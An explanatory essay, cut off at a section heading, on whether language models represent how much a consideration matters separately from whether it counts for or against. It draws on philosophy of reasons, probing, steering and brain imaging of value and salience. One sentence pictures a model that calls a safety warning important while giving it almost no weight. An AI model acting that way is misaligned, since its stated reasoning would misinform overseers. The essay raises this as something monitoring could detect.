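# Do Language Models Represent How Much a Consideration Matters Separately from Whether It Counts For or Against?

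## Weight, direction and how a model's activations are read

When a person decides whether to take a job, each relevant fact counts for or against taking it, and some facts matter more than others. People also ask about such decisions when they use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. Researchers can extract these lists and investigate whether they represent how much a fact matters separately from which side it counts on, or only a blend of the two.

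Take Maya, who has an offer from a firm in another city. The salary would clear her debts within a year. The office is next to a swimming pool she likes. The firm uses software that she finds clumsy. And she would have to leave her father, who needs care every day. Each of these is a consideration, meaning a fact or feature of a situation that bears on what to do or how to judge it. The direction of a consideration is whether it counts for or against; the letter s stands for it, and equals +1 or −1. The weight of a consideration is how much it matters, whichever way it counts, and the letter m stands for that, a number of zero or more. Multiplying the two gives signed value, v = s × m, a single scale from very bad to very good. With invented weights out of ten, Maya's decision looks like this:

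| Consideration | Direction (s) | Weight (m) | Signed value (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The salary clears her debts | +1 | 9 | +9 |
| The office is near a pool | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| The software is clumsy | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Her father needs daily care | −1 | 9 | −9 |

The debts and the father are at opposite ends of the signed scale, eighteen points apart, but they have equal weight. The two trivial considerations fall in the middle when sorted by signed value and at the bottom when sorted by weight. Dropping any minus sign from the signed value v gives the weight m, but this is a further step of computation, and only experiments can show whether a language model performs it.

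### Weight and direction in philosophy

Moral philosophers usually call a consideration a "reason", and they discuss this topic as "the weight of reasons". Lord and Maguire's edited collection *Weighing Reasons* (2016) describes reasons as counting in favour of actions or attitudes "to some degree". In *The Weight of Reasons*, Fogal and Risberg explain that degree using the distinction in physics between scalars, such as mass and speed, which have only an amount, and vectors, such as force and velocity, which also have a direction. On their account, weight is a scalar, the amount of support a reason provides, while support itself resembles a vector because it is always support for something. In the notation above, their weight is m and their support is close to v.

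Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, defends the view that a reason against an action bears on that action with negative weight. He argues against treating it as a reason for not doing the action. His view makes something like signed value the basic quantity, so if a network represented only signed value, that would not be an obvious mistake.

Direction also depends on how someone describes the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes a bystander who could save a child from a burning building but would be severely burned. The burns can be described as a reason for standing by or a reason against going in. The entry reports Chris Tucker's view that both descriptions refer to the same relation, just as "Joe is taller than Jack" and "Jack is shorter than Joe" describe one difference in height. Similarly, Maya's father counts against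 taking the job and, equally, for staying put. Rewording the question flips s without changing m, which gives an experimenter an easy way to vary direction.

Weight can also change with the alternative. The salary matters a great deal when the alternative is Maya's present job, but hardly at all when it is a second offer at the same pay. Philosophers call such reasons contrastive, and they dispute whether any exist. It is best to hold the alternative fixed when writing test items about weight.

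*Weighing Reasons*, Way's review of Lord and Maguire's book of the same title, describes what Way calls the simple weighing model. You add up the weights of the reasons for an action, add up the weights of the reasons against it, and should act if the first total is larger. If the totals are equal, either choice is open. Maya has 11 on each side, so by this model she may go or stay.

Way also lists problems with the model. Heat and rain each count against going for a run, yet together they may count against it less than either alone, because the rain relieves the heat. Joshua Gert argues that a reason has two weights, one for how well it justifies an action and one for how well it makes an action required. The prospect of severe burns strongly justifies staying out of a burning building but does little to require it. If Gert is right, m is two numbers, and a researcher who asks a language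 model "how much does this matter?" may be measuring a mixture of them.

Another complication is more useful here because it changes only a reason's weight. *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance* (Vorobej, 2012) describes two examples from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy about a woman who is in trouble and needs help. Her need is a reason to help her. If I am the only other person around, that fact is not itself a reason to help, but it strengthens the reason her need gives me. Dancy calls such a fact an intensifier. If the trouble is all her own fault, that fact is not a reason for or against helping, but it weakens the reason to help. Dancy calls it an attenuator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares facts like these to dimmer dials and contrasts them with on/off switches such as coercion, which may stop a promise from being a reason at all.

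Suppose Maya's sister offers to move in with their father. Her offer reduces the weight of his need, perhaps from 9 to 4, and so breaks the tie in favour of going, even though it isn't a reason to join this particular firm.

Context can also reverse a reason's direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny is sometimes a reason to make it and sometimes a reason to keep quiet. The same entry records an objection to Dancy's whole scheme, that the so-called intensifier may be part of a larger reason, "she needs help and nobody else is around". The objection hardly matters for an experiment, because on either reading, adding a sentence that says nobody else is around raises the weight, keeps the direction, and leaves the words that state her need unchanged.

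The philosophers mostly ask how much things really matter, morally or prudentially, and the Stanford entry on weighing reasons sets aside how a person should weigh them while deliberating. For a language model, the question is instead how much weight the model gives a consideration, rightly or wrongly.

### From text to activations

A language model starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and giving each one a number. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" becomes token 1777. The model then replaces each token's number with a vector, a list of numbers that is usually more than a thousand long in current models. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, stages of computation that mix in information from other tokens. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" in "the river bank" therefore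 differs from the one in "the bank refused the loan".

The residual stream is a list of numbers the model keeps for each token, and every layer adds its output to that list. If the list is (1, 4) and the next layer computes (2, −1), the list becomes (3, 3). An activation is the list the model computed for a piece of text at a given layer, here (3, 3). After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token, selects one token, and repeats the process with the longer text.

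Most methods for reading activations rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent properties as axes in the space of possible activations. Braun writes an activation z as z = z⊥ + αf, where f is a unit vector along a property's axis and z⊥ is the rest of z. The coefficient α is how far z extends along that axis, and so measures how strongly the property is present. The standard example is sentiment, whose axis runs from bad to good.

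Signed value can be read almost directly from an axis of that kind. Maya's debts would sit far out on the good side, her father's need far out on the bad side, and the pool and the software near the middle. A separate axis for weight would put the debts and her father's need together at one end and the pool and the software together at the other.

The hypothesis that properties lie along axes is only partly true. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of the field, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much stronger support for the claim that some properties lie along axes than for the claim that all do. Braun agrees, and thinks the claim about all properties is almost certainly false. He cites experiments on small networks with "onion-like" axes, where the inner and outer shells mark different classes of thing instead of degrees of one thing, so distance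 from the centre does not always indicate intensity.

### Methods for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a weighted sum that researchers fit to read a property from activations. For example, they might fit a probe to a thousand activations labeled "heavy" or "light" and get "twice the first number minus the third", which is high for heavy considerations and low for light ones. Researchers can compute a difference-of-means vector without fitting, by subtracting the average activation of one group from the average of the other. If the heavy considerations average (5, 1) and the light ones (2, 1), the vector is (3, 0).

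A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large dictionary. Each vector in the dictionary is a feature. An activation on the word "hospital" might be rebuilt as 0.8 times a medicine feature plus 0.3 times a building feature. Researchers use this second network because of superposition, the idea that a model holds more properties than an activation has numbers, so the properties' axes have to overlap. Bartoszcze and colleagues point out that changing one property can disturb others because of this overlap.

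Those methods read activations. Others change them. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to see what changes in the output; with a vector for positive sentiment, a restaurant review should come out warmer. Ablation removes something from the activations, for instance everything that lies along one vector. For an activation a and a vector u, the arithmetic is

a′ = a − (a · u / |u|²) u

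where a · u is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. With u = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher could give the model Maya's case twice, once with a father who needs care every day and once with a father who needs a lift once a year, copy the activation on the word "father" from the first run into the second, and check whether the advice moves toward staying.

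Steering does not always work. Braun tested it on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. Steering vectors usually work on average, but on some questions they do nothing or push the wrong way, and on some behaviours they fail altogether. Braun found that they worked better where the pairs of examples used to make the vector differed in a consistent way, and where the two groups of activations separated cleanly along it. He concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. A failed attempt to steer weight would therefore be ambiguous, because the model might not represent weight, or might represent it in a form that a single vector cannot capture.

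### Three measures

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a probe scores a random item from one group above a random item from the other. If two heavy considerations score 0.9 and 0.4 and two light ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the heavy one scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

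R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a set of predictions accounts for. Maya's true weights are 9, 2, 2 and 9. Predictions of 8, 3, 3 and 8 are each off by one, so their squared errors total 4. Predicting the average, 5.5, every time gives a total of 49 and an R² of zero. The first set of predictions has an R² of 1 − 4/49, or about 0.92.

AUROC measures only whether items are ranked correctly, while R² measures how closely predicted amounts match the actual ones, so a model that represented only the ranking could score well on AUROC and badly on R². A similar distinction appears in philosophy. According to Suikkanen's (2016) review of *Weighing Reasons*, Lord and Maguire's opening chapter considers whether weights are basic and explain which reasons are weightier than others, or whether the relation "weightier than" is basic and explains the weights.

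Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them, ignoring their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, such as (1, 0) and (3, 0), about 0.71 for (1, 0) and (1, 1), 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Two random vectors with thousands of entries nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0, so even 0.3 between two axes in a large model is substantial overlap. If the cosine similarity between a weight axis and a signed-value axis were well away from 0, moving an activation along one axis would also move it along the other.

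A low similarity between two vectors is harder to interpret. Braun made steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well, so two vectors can evidently differ without representing different properties.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

If a probe read weight from the activations in Maya's case with an AUROC of 0.95, that would show only that the information is available there. The prompt states that her father needs care every day, and any model that is good at continuing the text has to carry that fact forward in some form. A probe with thousands of adjustable multipliers can turn the fact into a score for weight even if the model never computes one. A probe may well be able to tell from the same activations whether the prompt used British or American spelling, which should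 have no influence on whether Maya moves.

The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with weight. If most of the heavy considerations in the training examples mention family or money, a probe for those topics will look like a probe for weight until somebody tests it on a heavy consideration about another topic, such as a noisy neighbour.

A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. Bartoszcze and colleagues mention work on a network that stored the state of a game board in a highly non-linear form, which a simple weighted sum would probably miss.

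To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on it. Bartoszcze and colleagues point out that when altering a representation changes the output in a predictable way, a passive by-product would not explain the change. The change has to be predictable because adding almost any vector strongly enough will alter what a model writes, and Braun notes that strong steering can degrade the text itself. An added vector is evidence about weight if it makes Maya's father count for more and leaves the advice fluent and otherwise sensible, but not if it only makes the answer longer and more agitated.

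Does a language model represent weight separately from direction and from signed value? If it does, can researchers steer that representation so that the debts count more strongly for taking the job and the father counts more strongly for staying? And could reading it help with monitoring, for instance by exposing a model that writes that a safety warning is important but gives it almost no weight in its decision?

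Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies weight and direction fully independently. The evidence comes from related quantities, including signed value, the stated intensity of pain and pleasure, arousal, stakes, urgency, and decision weight, which is how far a consideration moves a model's choice. Each of these overlaps with weight but can differ from it. Urgency, for example, can be high when weight is low, as when Maya has to choose her start date by midnight but it hardly matters which one she picks.

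## What would count as a separate representation of weight

A language model could advise Maya sensibly without representing the weight of her debts separately. Its activations might contain only signed value, v = s × m, or they might contain signed value on one axis and weight on another. They might have one axis for how good a consideration is and another for how bad it is, but none for weight in general. Or they might have no weight axis, either because heavier considerations produce longer activation vectors or because later layers compute weight from signed value when it is needed.

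Four considerations, a strong and a weak one on each side, are enough to compare these accounts. For each consideration, the table gives the two numbers in the activation that would carry the relevant information.

| v | m | Signed value only | Signed value and weight | How good and how bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 0) |
| +1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
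| −3 | 3 | (−3, 0) | (−3, 3) | (0, 3) |

If the model has a weight axis, the second number is the weight. If it has two one-sided axes, good considerations change only the first number and bad ones change only the second.

If an activation contained only signed value, its length would equal the weight, since (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have length 3. But real activations also carry the topic, the grammar and much else. Suppose these together contribute a component of length 100 at right angles to value. A consideration of weight 3 then has an activation of length 100.045, and one of weight 1 has an activation of length 100.005, a difference much smaller than the ordinary variation between sentences. For length to be a usable record of weight, the model would have to stretch the whole activation, say from 100 to 110, whenever a consideration was heavy.

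Later layers could also compute the weight m from the signed value v in one step. One unit outputs v when v is positive and zero otherwise, another outputs −v when v is negative and zero otherwise, and adding the two gives m. Language models contain many units that work roughly like this. Weight might therefore be missing from the activations at one layer and present at the next, so it makes sense to test every layer.

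### Balancing the test items

A crossed design is a set of test items in which every level of weight occurs equally often with each direction. The four considerations in the table are the smallest example. Their signed values average 0 and their weights average 2. To get the covariance of the two, multiply each item's distance from one average by its distance from the other, and take the mean:

(3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + (−1) × (−1) + (−3) × 1) / 4 = 0

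Because weight (m) and signed value (v) have zero covariance across these items, the best linear prediction of m from v is 2 for every item, which gives an R² of zero. If a model represents only signed value, a linear probe for weight will fail on these items.

If the values are instead v = +1, +1, −3 and −3, the weights are 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the formula m = (3 − v)/2 predicts all four exactly, for an R² of 1, even though the activation holds only signed value. The probe is measuring how negative a consideration is, so it would assign a weight of 0 to one with v = +3, whose true weight is 3. A researcher who trained and tested on unbalanced items like these would not discover the error, because the test items have the same imbalance as the training items.

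A milder imbalance produces a weaker form of the same illusion. Suppose that heavy items have a weight of 3, light items have a weight of 1, and the probe reads only badness. Every heavy bad item scores above every light item, and every heavy good item scores below every light item. The probe's AUROC for telling heavy from light therefore equals the share of heavy items that are bad. If three quarters of them are bad, the AUROC is 0.75, which looks respectable. Any set of high-stakes situations that consists mostly of dangers carries this risk.

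Balancing is harder than it looks, because equal amounts may not have equal weight. A model may treat losing $100 as more important than gaining $100, and pairing the two would then make the bad side heavier. Rewording the question avoids this, because the same fact then appears on both sides. Changing how often Maya's father needs care varies the weight, and the combinations make a small crossed design:

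| | Should Maya take the job? | Should Maya stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Her father needs care every day | Against, heavy | For, heavy |
| Her father needs a lift once a year | Against, light | For, light |

A probe could still succeed by detecting unhappiness, because her father's illness is an unhappy fact whichever question the prompt asks. A good test set would also include happy facts of both weights, such as the debts and the pool, under both questions.

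A probe can also detect differences in wording rather than weight. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied how small language models represent whether a statement is true, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". When the sentences ended on the word that differed, a probe on the models' initial word vectors, before any layer had run, had an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models, where chance is 0.5. Ending on that word also made truth look as though it lay on a single axis in every model, because the probe was partly detecting the word itself. Ending every sentence with a full stop and reading the activation there removed the problem. An experimenter who probed for weight at the words "every day" and "once a year" would have the same problem.

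### Value and salience in the brain

Neuroscientists encountered this confound years before anyone probed a language model for weight. They call the signed quantity value and the unsigned one salience, meaning how important a stimulus is, whether good or bad. *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain* (2014) points out that if people in a brain scanner see only attractive foods, the most attractive food is also the most important one, so value and salience are perfectly correlated. In the food-packaging study *Appearance Matters*, the striatum, a region deep in the brain, was more active for packages that people chose than for ones they did not. Because the experiment included no unpleasant products, it could not show whether the activity reflected value, salience or both.

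Litt, Plassmann and colleagues (2010), in *Dissociating Valuation and Saliency Signals during Decision-Making*, added the unpleasant products. Twenty people in a scanner looked at pictures of sixty foods. Half were snacks most people like, such as potato chips, and half were foods most people dislike, such as liverwurst and baby food. The participants answered Strong No, No, Yes or Strong Yes when asked whether they wanted to eat each food after the experiment. They had reason to be honest, because the researchers then picked one trial at random and acted on the answer.

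The researchers scored the four answers, from Strong No to Strong Yes, as −2, −1, +1 and +2 for value (v) and as 2, 1, 1 and 2 for salience (m). Activity in a region that tracks value should rise steadily from Strong No to Strong Yes. A region that tracks salience should be more active for the two strong answers than for the two in the middle.

Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and parts of the anterior and posterior cingulate cortex tracked value but not salience. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, the posterior insula and several areas involved in movement tracked salience but not value. The ventral striatum and a visual area called the cuneus tracked both. People also answered faster when their answer was strong, whether it was yes or no, so salience was reflected in behaviour too.

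Defining salience as the size of the answer assumes that strongly liked and strongly disliked foods are equally salient. That assumption was reasonable here, since activity in the salience regions did not differ significantly between Strong Yes and Strong No. A bigger limitation, which Litt and colleagues acknowledge, is that their experiment cannot separate attention, arousal and preparing to press a button, all of which may increase when something matters. A language-model probe would have the same ambiguity even if the items were balanced.

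Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation*, repeated the test with four kinds of outcome: pleasant faces, electric shocks to the ankle, winning money and losing money. Each kind had four levels, with wins ranging from $1 to $100. Eighteen people rated how pleasant each upcoming outcome seemed, from 1 to 9. The study used the rating as the measure of value and its squared distance from the midpoint of 5 as the measure of salience, so ratings of 1 and 9 both gave a salience of 16.

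Orbitofrontal activity again rose with value, activity in the anterior insula was higher at both extremes of value than in the middle, and activity in the ventral striatum followed both value and salience. Because the outcomes were varied, these signals are less likely to be specific to food or money. Zhang and colleagues also distinguished salience due to value from the visual salience of the cue, which appeared mostly in sensory areas. The two experiments gave different results for the rostral anterior cingulate, which followed value in the food study and mainly salience in this one. The evidence that brains track both value and salience is therefore stronger than the evidence about which regions track each.

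A V-shaped response in a brain scan has two possible explanations, because scans average over enormous numbers of neurons. The neurons in a region may respond to importance, or half of them may respond to good things and the other half to bad things. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) treats separate populations for good and bad outcomes as a distinct possibility. Recordings from single neurons can detect such populations.

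Their review describes monkeys that worked for one or three drops of juice and risked a time-out of one or eight seconds if they failed. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fired most when the reward was large and least when the penalty was large. Neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, fired more when either the reward or the penalty was large than when both were small. In the amygdala, cues for good outcomes and cues for bad outcomes seem to affect different neurons. The mixed response of the ventral striatum may have a similar explanation, since in rats some of its neurons followed value and others followed how motivated the animal was. Across these regions, the brain seems to contain examples of nearly every account in the first table.

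### Training on good considerations and testing on bad ones

Another way to tell the accounts apart is to train a probe on one kind of item and test it on another. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used this idea with monkeys, counting a variable as abstract if a decoder (a probe for neurons) trained under some task conditions still worked under others. For weight, the obvious version is to train a probe to distinguish slightly good considerations from very good ones, using only good considerations, and then test it on bad ones.

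No published paper appears to work out what each account implies for this test, but it takes only a little algebra. Write the relevant part of the activation as

h = a·v·u₁ + b·m·u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, a is how strongly the activation carries signed value, and b is how strongly it carries weight. For good considerations v equals m, so

h = m(a·u₁ + b·u₂)

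Many different weighted sums would recover m from these activations. The minimum-norm probe is the one with the smallest multipliers, and common fitting methods, which penalise large multipliers, tend towards it. It is

w = (a·u₁ + b·u₂) / (a² + b²)

and multiplying it out confirms that w · h = m. For bad considerations v equals −m, so h = m(−a·u₁ + b·u₂), and the same probe gives

w · h = m × (b² − a²) / (a² + b²)

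The fraction is the slope of the transfer test, which is how much the probe's reading rises when the true weight of a bad consideration rises by one.

| Signed value (a) | Weight (b) | Slope on bad considerations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 |

If a = 2 and b = 1, a good consideration of weight 3 has the activation (6, 3) and a bad one has (−6, 3). The probe, (0.4, 0.2), gives 2.4 + 0.6 = 3 for the good one, which is correct, but −2.4 + 0.6 = −1.8 for the bad one. Its output for bad considerations decreases as their weight increases.

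Yet the model in this example has a usable weight axis, since a probe that used only the second number would return 3 for both considerations. Training only on good items didn't favor the second number, because signed value was just as informative for those items and had a stronger signal. A negative slope therefore shows that signed value is stronger than weight in the activation, and only a slope of −1 suggests that weight is missing. To find a weaker weight axis, researchers also need to train on a crossed design.

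Researchers should report the slope as well as the AUROC. Without noise, slopes of −0.1 and −1 would both put the bad items in exactly the wrong order, giving an AUROC of 0.

A slope of zero is the most awkward result. Suppose the model has two one-sided axes, p for how good and n for how bad, at right angles and with the same scale c. How good a consideration is equals (m + v)/2, which is m for good considerations and zero for bad ones. How bad it is equals (m − v)/2. The activation is then

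h = c·(m + v)/2·p + c·(m − v)/2·n

and rearranging gives

h = (c/2)·v·(p − n) + (c/2)·m·(p + n)

The vectors p − n and p + n are at right angles and both have length √2, so this is the earlier formula with a and b both equal to c/√2. Two equal one-sided axes are therefore the same as a signed-value axis and a weight axis of equal strength, rotated by 45 degrees. In the first table, for example, rotating (3, 3) and (−3, 3) clockwise by 45 degrees gives (4.24, 0) and (0, 4.24), which are (3, 0) and (0, 3) scaled by √2.

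The activations are the same under these two accounts, so no probe can distinguish them, however much data it is trained on. A probe trained on the crossed design would recover weight perfectly under either account, in one case by adding "how good" to "how bad". Whether it is right to say that the model represents weight then depends on whether later layers use the sum, which steering experiments would have to test.

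In real models the one-sided axes need not be at right angles or have the same scale. If good considerations have scale c, bad ones have scale d, and the angle between their axes is θ, training on good items and testing on bad ones gives a slope of (d/c) × cos θ. The reverse gives (c/d) × cos θ. Running the test both ways is useful because the product of the two slopes is cos² θ, whatever the scales, and a large gap between them shows that the model represents one side more strongly than the other.

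The closest result from brain research is in *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain*, which found that patterns of orbitofrontal activity for the value of good outcomes resemble those for bad outcomes. The paper concludes that both lie on one common scale, as expected if the activity represents signed value.

### The same pattern in research on truth

The same algebra appears in research on whether language models represent truth. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" are both true, but the first affirms something and the second denies it. Truth corresponds to weight here, and affirming or denying corresponds to direction, because truth is the property that should stay the same across both kinds of sentence.

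Vicidomini fitted a truth axis to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The axis separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually ranked false statements above true ones. The truth axes for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If we use that figure in place of the slope in the transfer formula and assume equal scales, the part that flips with negation is about 1.6 times as strong as the part that does not.

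The model still had a general representation of truth that does not flip for negated sentences. An axis that combined both kinds of sentence sorted the negated ones with an AUROC of 0.954. From the earlier result of 0.079 alone, a reader would have wrongly concluded that the model had no such representation.

Automatic searches can also miss the general axis. Vicidomini searched mixed data for the strongest axis without labelling the negated sentences. The resulting axis had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the negation axis and only 0.157 with the general truth axis. If signed value is stronger than weight, a search for the axis along which considerations vary most will probably find signed value first.

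Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the answer also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative statements classified negated ones almost exactly backwards between layers 4 and 10, but worked well on both in the middle layers. At layer 7, the axis that flips with negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general axis for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general axis accounted for more. If the two axes are roughly at right angles, the formula gives a slope of about −0.6 at layer 7 and about zero at layer 12. A researcher who tested weight only at layer 7 could likewise find signed value and miss a weight axis that emerged five layers later.

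A model may also have a separate axis for direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) varied negation and the country in sentences about cities, and found three axes at right angles to each other in Llama-2. One tracked whether the whole sentence was true, another whether it would be true without the "not", and the third whether it contained a "not". The equivalents for considerations would be weight, signed value and direction. An extra axis for direction does not change the slope of the transfer test. Direction is constant across the good considerations used to train the probe, so using that axis does not improve the fit of a probe that already fits a baseline.

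None of this makes it likely that models represent weight. A great deal of text depends on truth, and a general measure of importance might be less useful to a model. The method still carries over to weight, and the experiments that come closest to using it on intensity involve stated pain and pleasure.

### Whether weight could lie in the length of an activation

The best evidence on length comes from Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They trained three kinds of probe on each of four datasets, using seven models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The first kind took the full activation as input, the second took the activation scaled to length 1, and the third took only the original activation's length.

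Removing the length barely changed accuracy. On a sentiment dataset, the full probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 92.5% of the time and the length-1 probe 92.4%. Across all the models and datasets, the two never differed by more than one percentage point. Length alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing, even for a Gemma model whose activation lengths vary far more than the other models' do.

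But the datasets were about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and none was about importance. Sentiment is a particularly poor test of the length account. If heavier considerations had longer activations, a rave review and a furious one would have equally long activations, so length couldn't distinguish them. The length account therefore predicts the near-chance result that Aparin and Gaintseva found. The toxicity data is more relevant because it contrasts text that contains something intense with text that doesn't. Length alone scored between 47% and 57% on it, which is modest evidence against the idea that intense text makes activations longer. A direct test would be whether a length-only probe can distinguish rave and furious reviews from lukewarm ones.

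Changing an activation's length had little effect on meaning, either. Aparin and Gaintseva steered activations strongly towards a concept and then lengthened them by 20%. The model then wrote much more fluently. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) fell from about 152 times its normal level to about 84 times, while the amount of the concept in the output hardly changed. For these concepts at least, length affects the coherence of the text more than its meaning.

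*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) prompted models to think about a concept at one of four intensity levels while writing an unrelated sentence. The researchers measured how far each activation extended along the concept's axis, and split that distance into the angle to the axis and the activation's overall length. In Gemma 3 27B, the angle accounted for most of the variation in that distance when the model had to think about the concept, while length made a noticeable difference when it had to avoid thinking about it. How intensely a model attends to a topic is different from how much the topic matters, but the result shows that length can carry some information that the angle leaves out.

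### What steering should do

What a steering vector contains depends on the examples a researcher compares to make it. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of comparison. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" is bipolar, because the sentences express opposite opinions. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film lasts two hours" is unipolar, because only the first sentence expresses an opinion.

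In the running example, with a = 2 and b = 1, good considerations of weight 3 average (6, 3), bad ones average (−6, 3), and neutral statements are at (0, 0).

| Comparison | Vector | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Good minus bad | (12, 0) | Signed value only |
| Good minus neutral | (6, 3) | A mixture, mostly signed value |
| Average of good and bad, minus neutral | (0, 3) | Weight only |

Bipolar vectors, the standard choice for sentiment, cancel out weight. To get a weight vector, a researcher should first average over considerations for and against, then subtract either neutral statements or light considerations from heavy ones. Subtracting light considerations is safer, because neutral statements differ from heavy considerations in more than weight: they aren't considerations at all.

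In Maya's original decision, the signed values are +9, +2, −2 and −9, which sum to zero. Suppose steering with a signed-value vector adds 3 to each. The values become +12, +5, +1 and −6, which sum to +12 and favour the job. The clumsy software has gone from −2 to +1, so it now counts slightly in favour. If the researcher instead applies the vector to whole options, both moving and staying look better, and the choice between them may not change.

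Adding a weight vector to one consideration should push the model's advice in the direction that consideration already favors, which a signed-value vector can't do for considerations on both sides. Adding 3 to the weight of her father's need changes its signed value from −9 to −12, and the model should advise Maya to stay. Adding 3 to the weight of the debts changes their signed value from +9 to +12, and the model should advise her to go. A researcher would have to add the vector only on the tokens that state the chosen consideration.

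Steering the whole prompt is much less informative. If steering multiplied every weight by the same factor, the ranking of the options would not change. With her sister's offer, her father's need has a weight of 4 and the total is +5. Doubling all the weights makes the total +10, and the model still advises going, though perhaps more confidently. But adding a fixed amount to every weight helps whichever side has more considerations. One reason of weight 9 beats three opposing reasons of weight 2 by 9 to 6, but if every weight increases by 3, it loses by 12 to 15. So if steering the whole prompt flips the advice, it may have made everything matter more without changing any of the model's priorities.

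If later layers compute the choice as a weighted sum of the activation's components, adding a fixed vector to the activation changes that sum by the same amount for every consideration. No fixed vector could then make good considerations count more in favour and bad ones count more against. For a weight vector to do this, later layers have to combine direction and weight in some other way, for example by multiplying them.

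Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues showed this contrast by steering five models on sentiment, politics and expressions of depression, then scoring the altered activations with a fixed classifier. Adding a bipolar vector raised the evidence for the positive side by 0.294 on positive examples and lowered the evidence for the negative side by the same amount on negative examples. They also tried an input-dependent method that stretches each activation away from the midpoint along twenty axes at once. It strengthened both sides in all thirty comparisons, by about 0.03 on average. When fitted only to positive and neutral examples, the same method strengthened both sides in only seven of thirty.

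Stretching would look like a change in weight even in a model with no weight axis, because multiplying signed value by 1.5 turns +3 into +4.5 and −3 into −4.5, which increases the weight of both. Success with a method that adapts to the input is therefore weak evidence for a weight axis, while success with one fixed vector would be strong evidence. Classifier scores also don't always carry over to text. When a GPT-6 model judged the steered models' writing, stretching along a single axis beat the unsteered version only 11.8% of the time, with ties not counted as wins.

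Language models can at least do something close to multiplying. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) examines how two models decide whether one sentence makes another true, false or unknown. "John did not visit Rome" makes "John visited Rome" false, but it leaves "John visited Oslo" unknown, because the negation matters only if both sentences are about the same event. Changing the parts of the activation that carried the match and the negation could produce the answers expected when the events match, and changing both parts together did so more reliably than changing either alone. The match only turns the negation's effect on or off, whereas weight would have to scale a consideration's effect by degrees. The experiment also covered only two models and one narrow task.

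Steering can also distinguish the two accounts that probing cannot. On the one-sided account, adding a weight vector raises "how good" and "how bad" by the same amount, so her father's need might go from (0, 9) to (3, 12). If later layers subtract the second number from the first, they still get −9 and the advice stays the same. If they instead multiply direction by weight, her father's need counts for more and the advice moves towards staying.

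If steering doesn't change the advice, the model might still have a weight axis but use it for something other than choosing. Steering might then make the model write four sentences about her father instead of one, while it still calls the decision a tie.

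## Signed value: evidence for a single scale from bad to good

The strongest alternative to a separate weight axis is that activations mostly represent signed value, on a single scale from bad to good. Researchers have found such scales for the sentiment of words, a model's preferences between tasks, its confidence in its own work, and pleasant and unpleasant states, and have steered models along them. But most of these experiments compared good items with bad ones without varying how much the items mattered, so they would probably have missed a weight axis even if the models had one.

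### The sentiment axis

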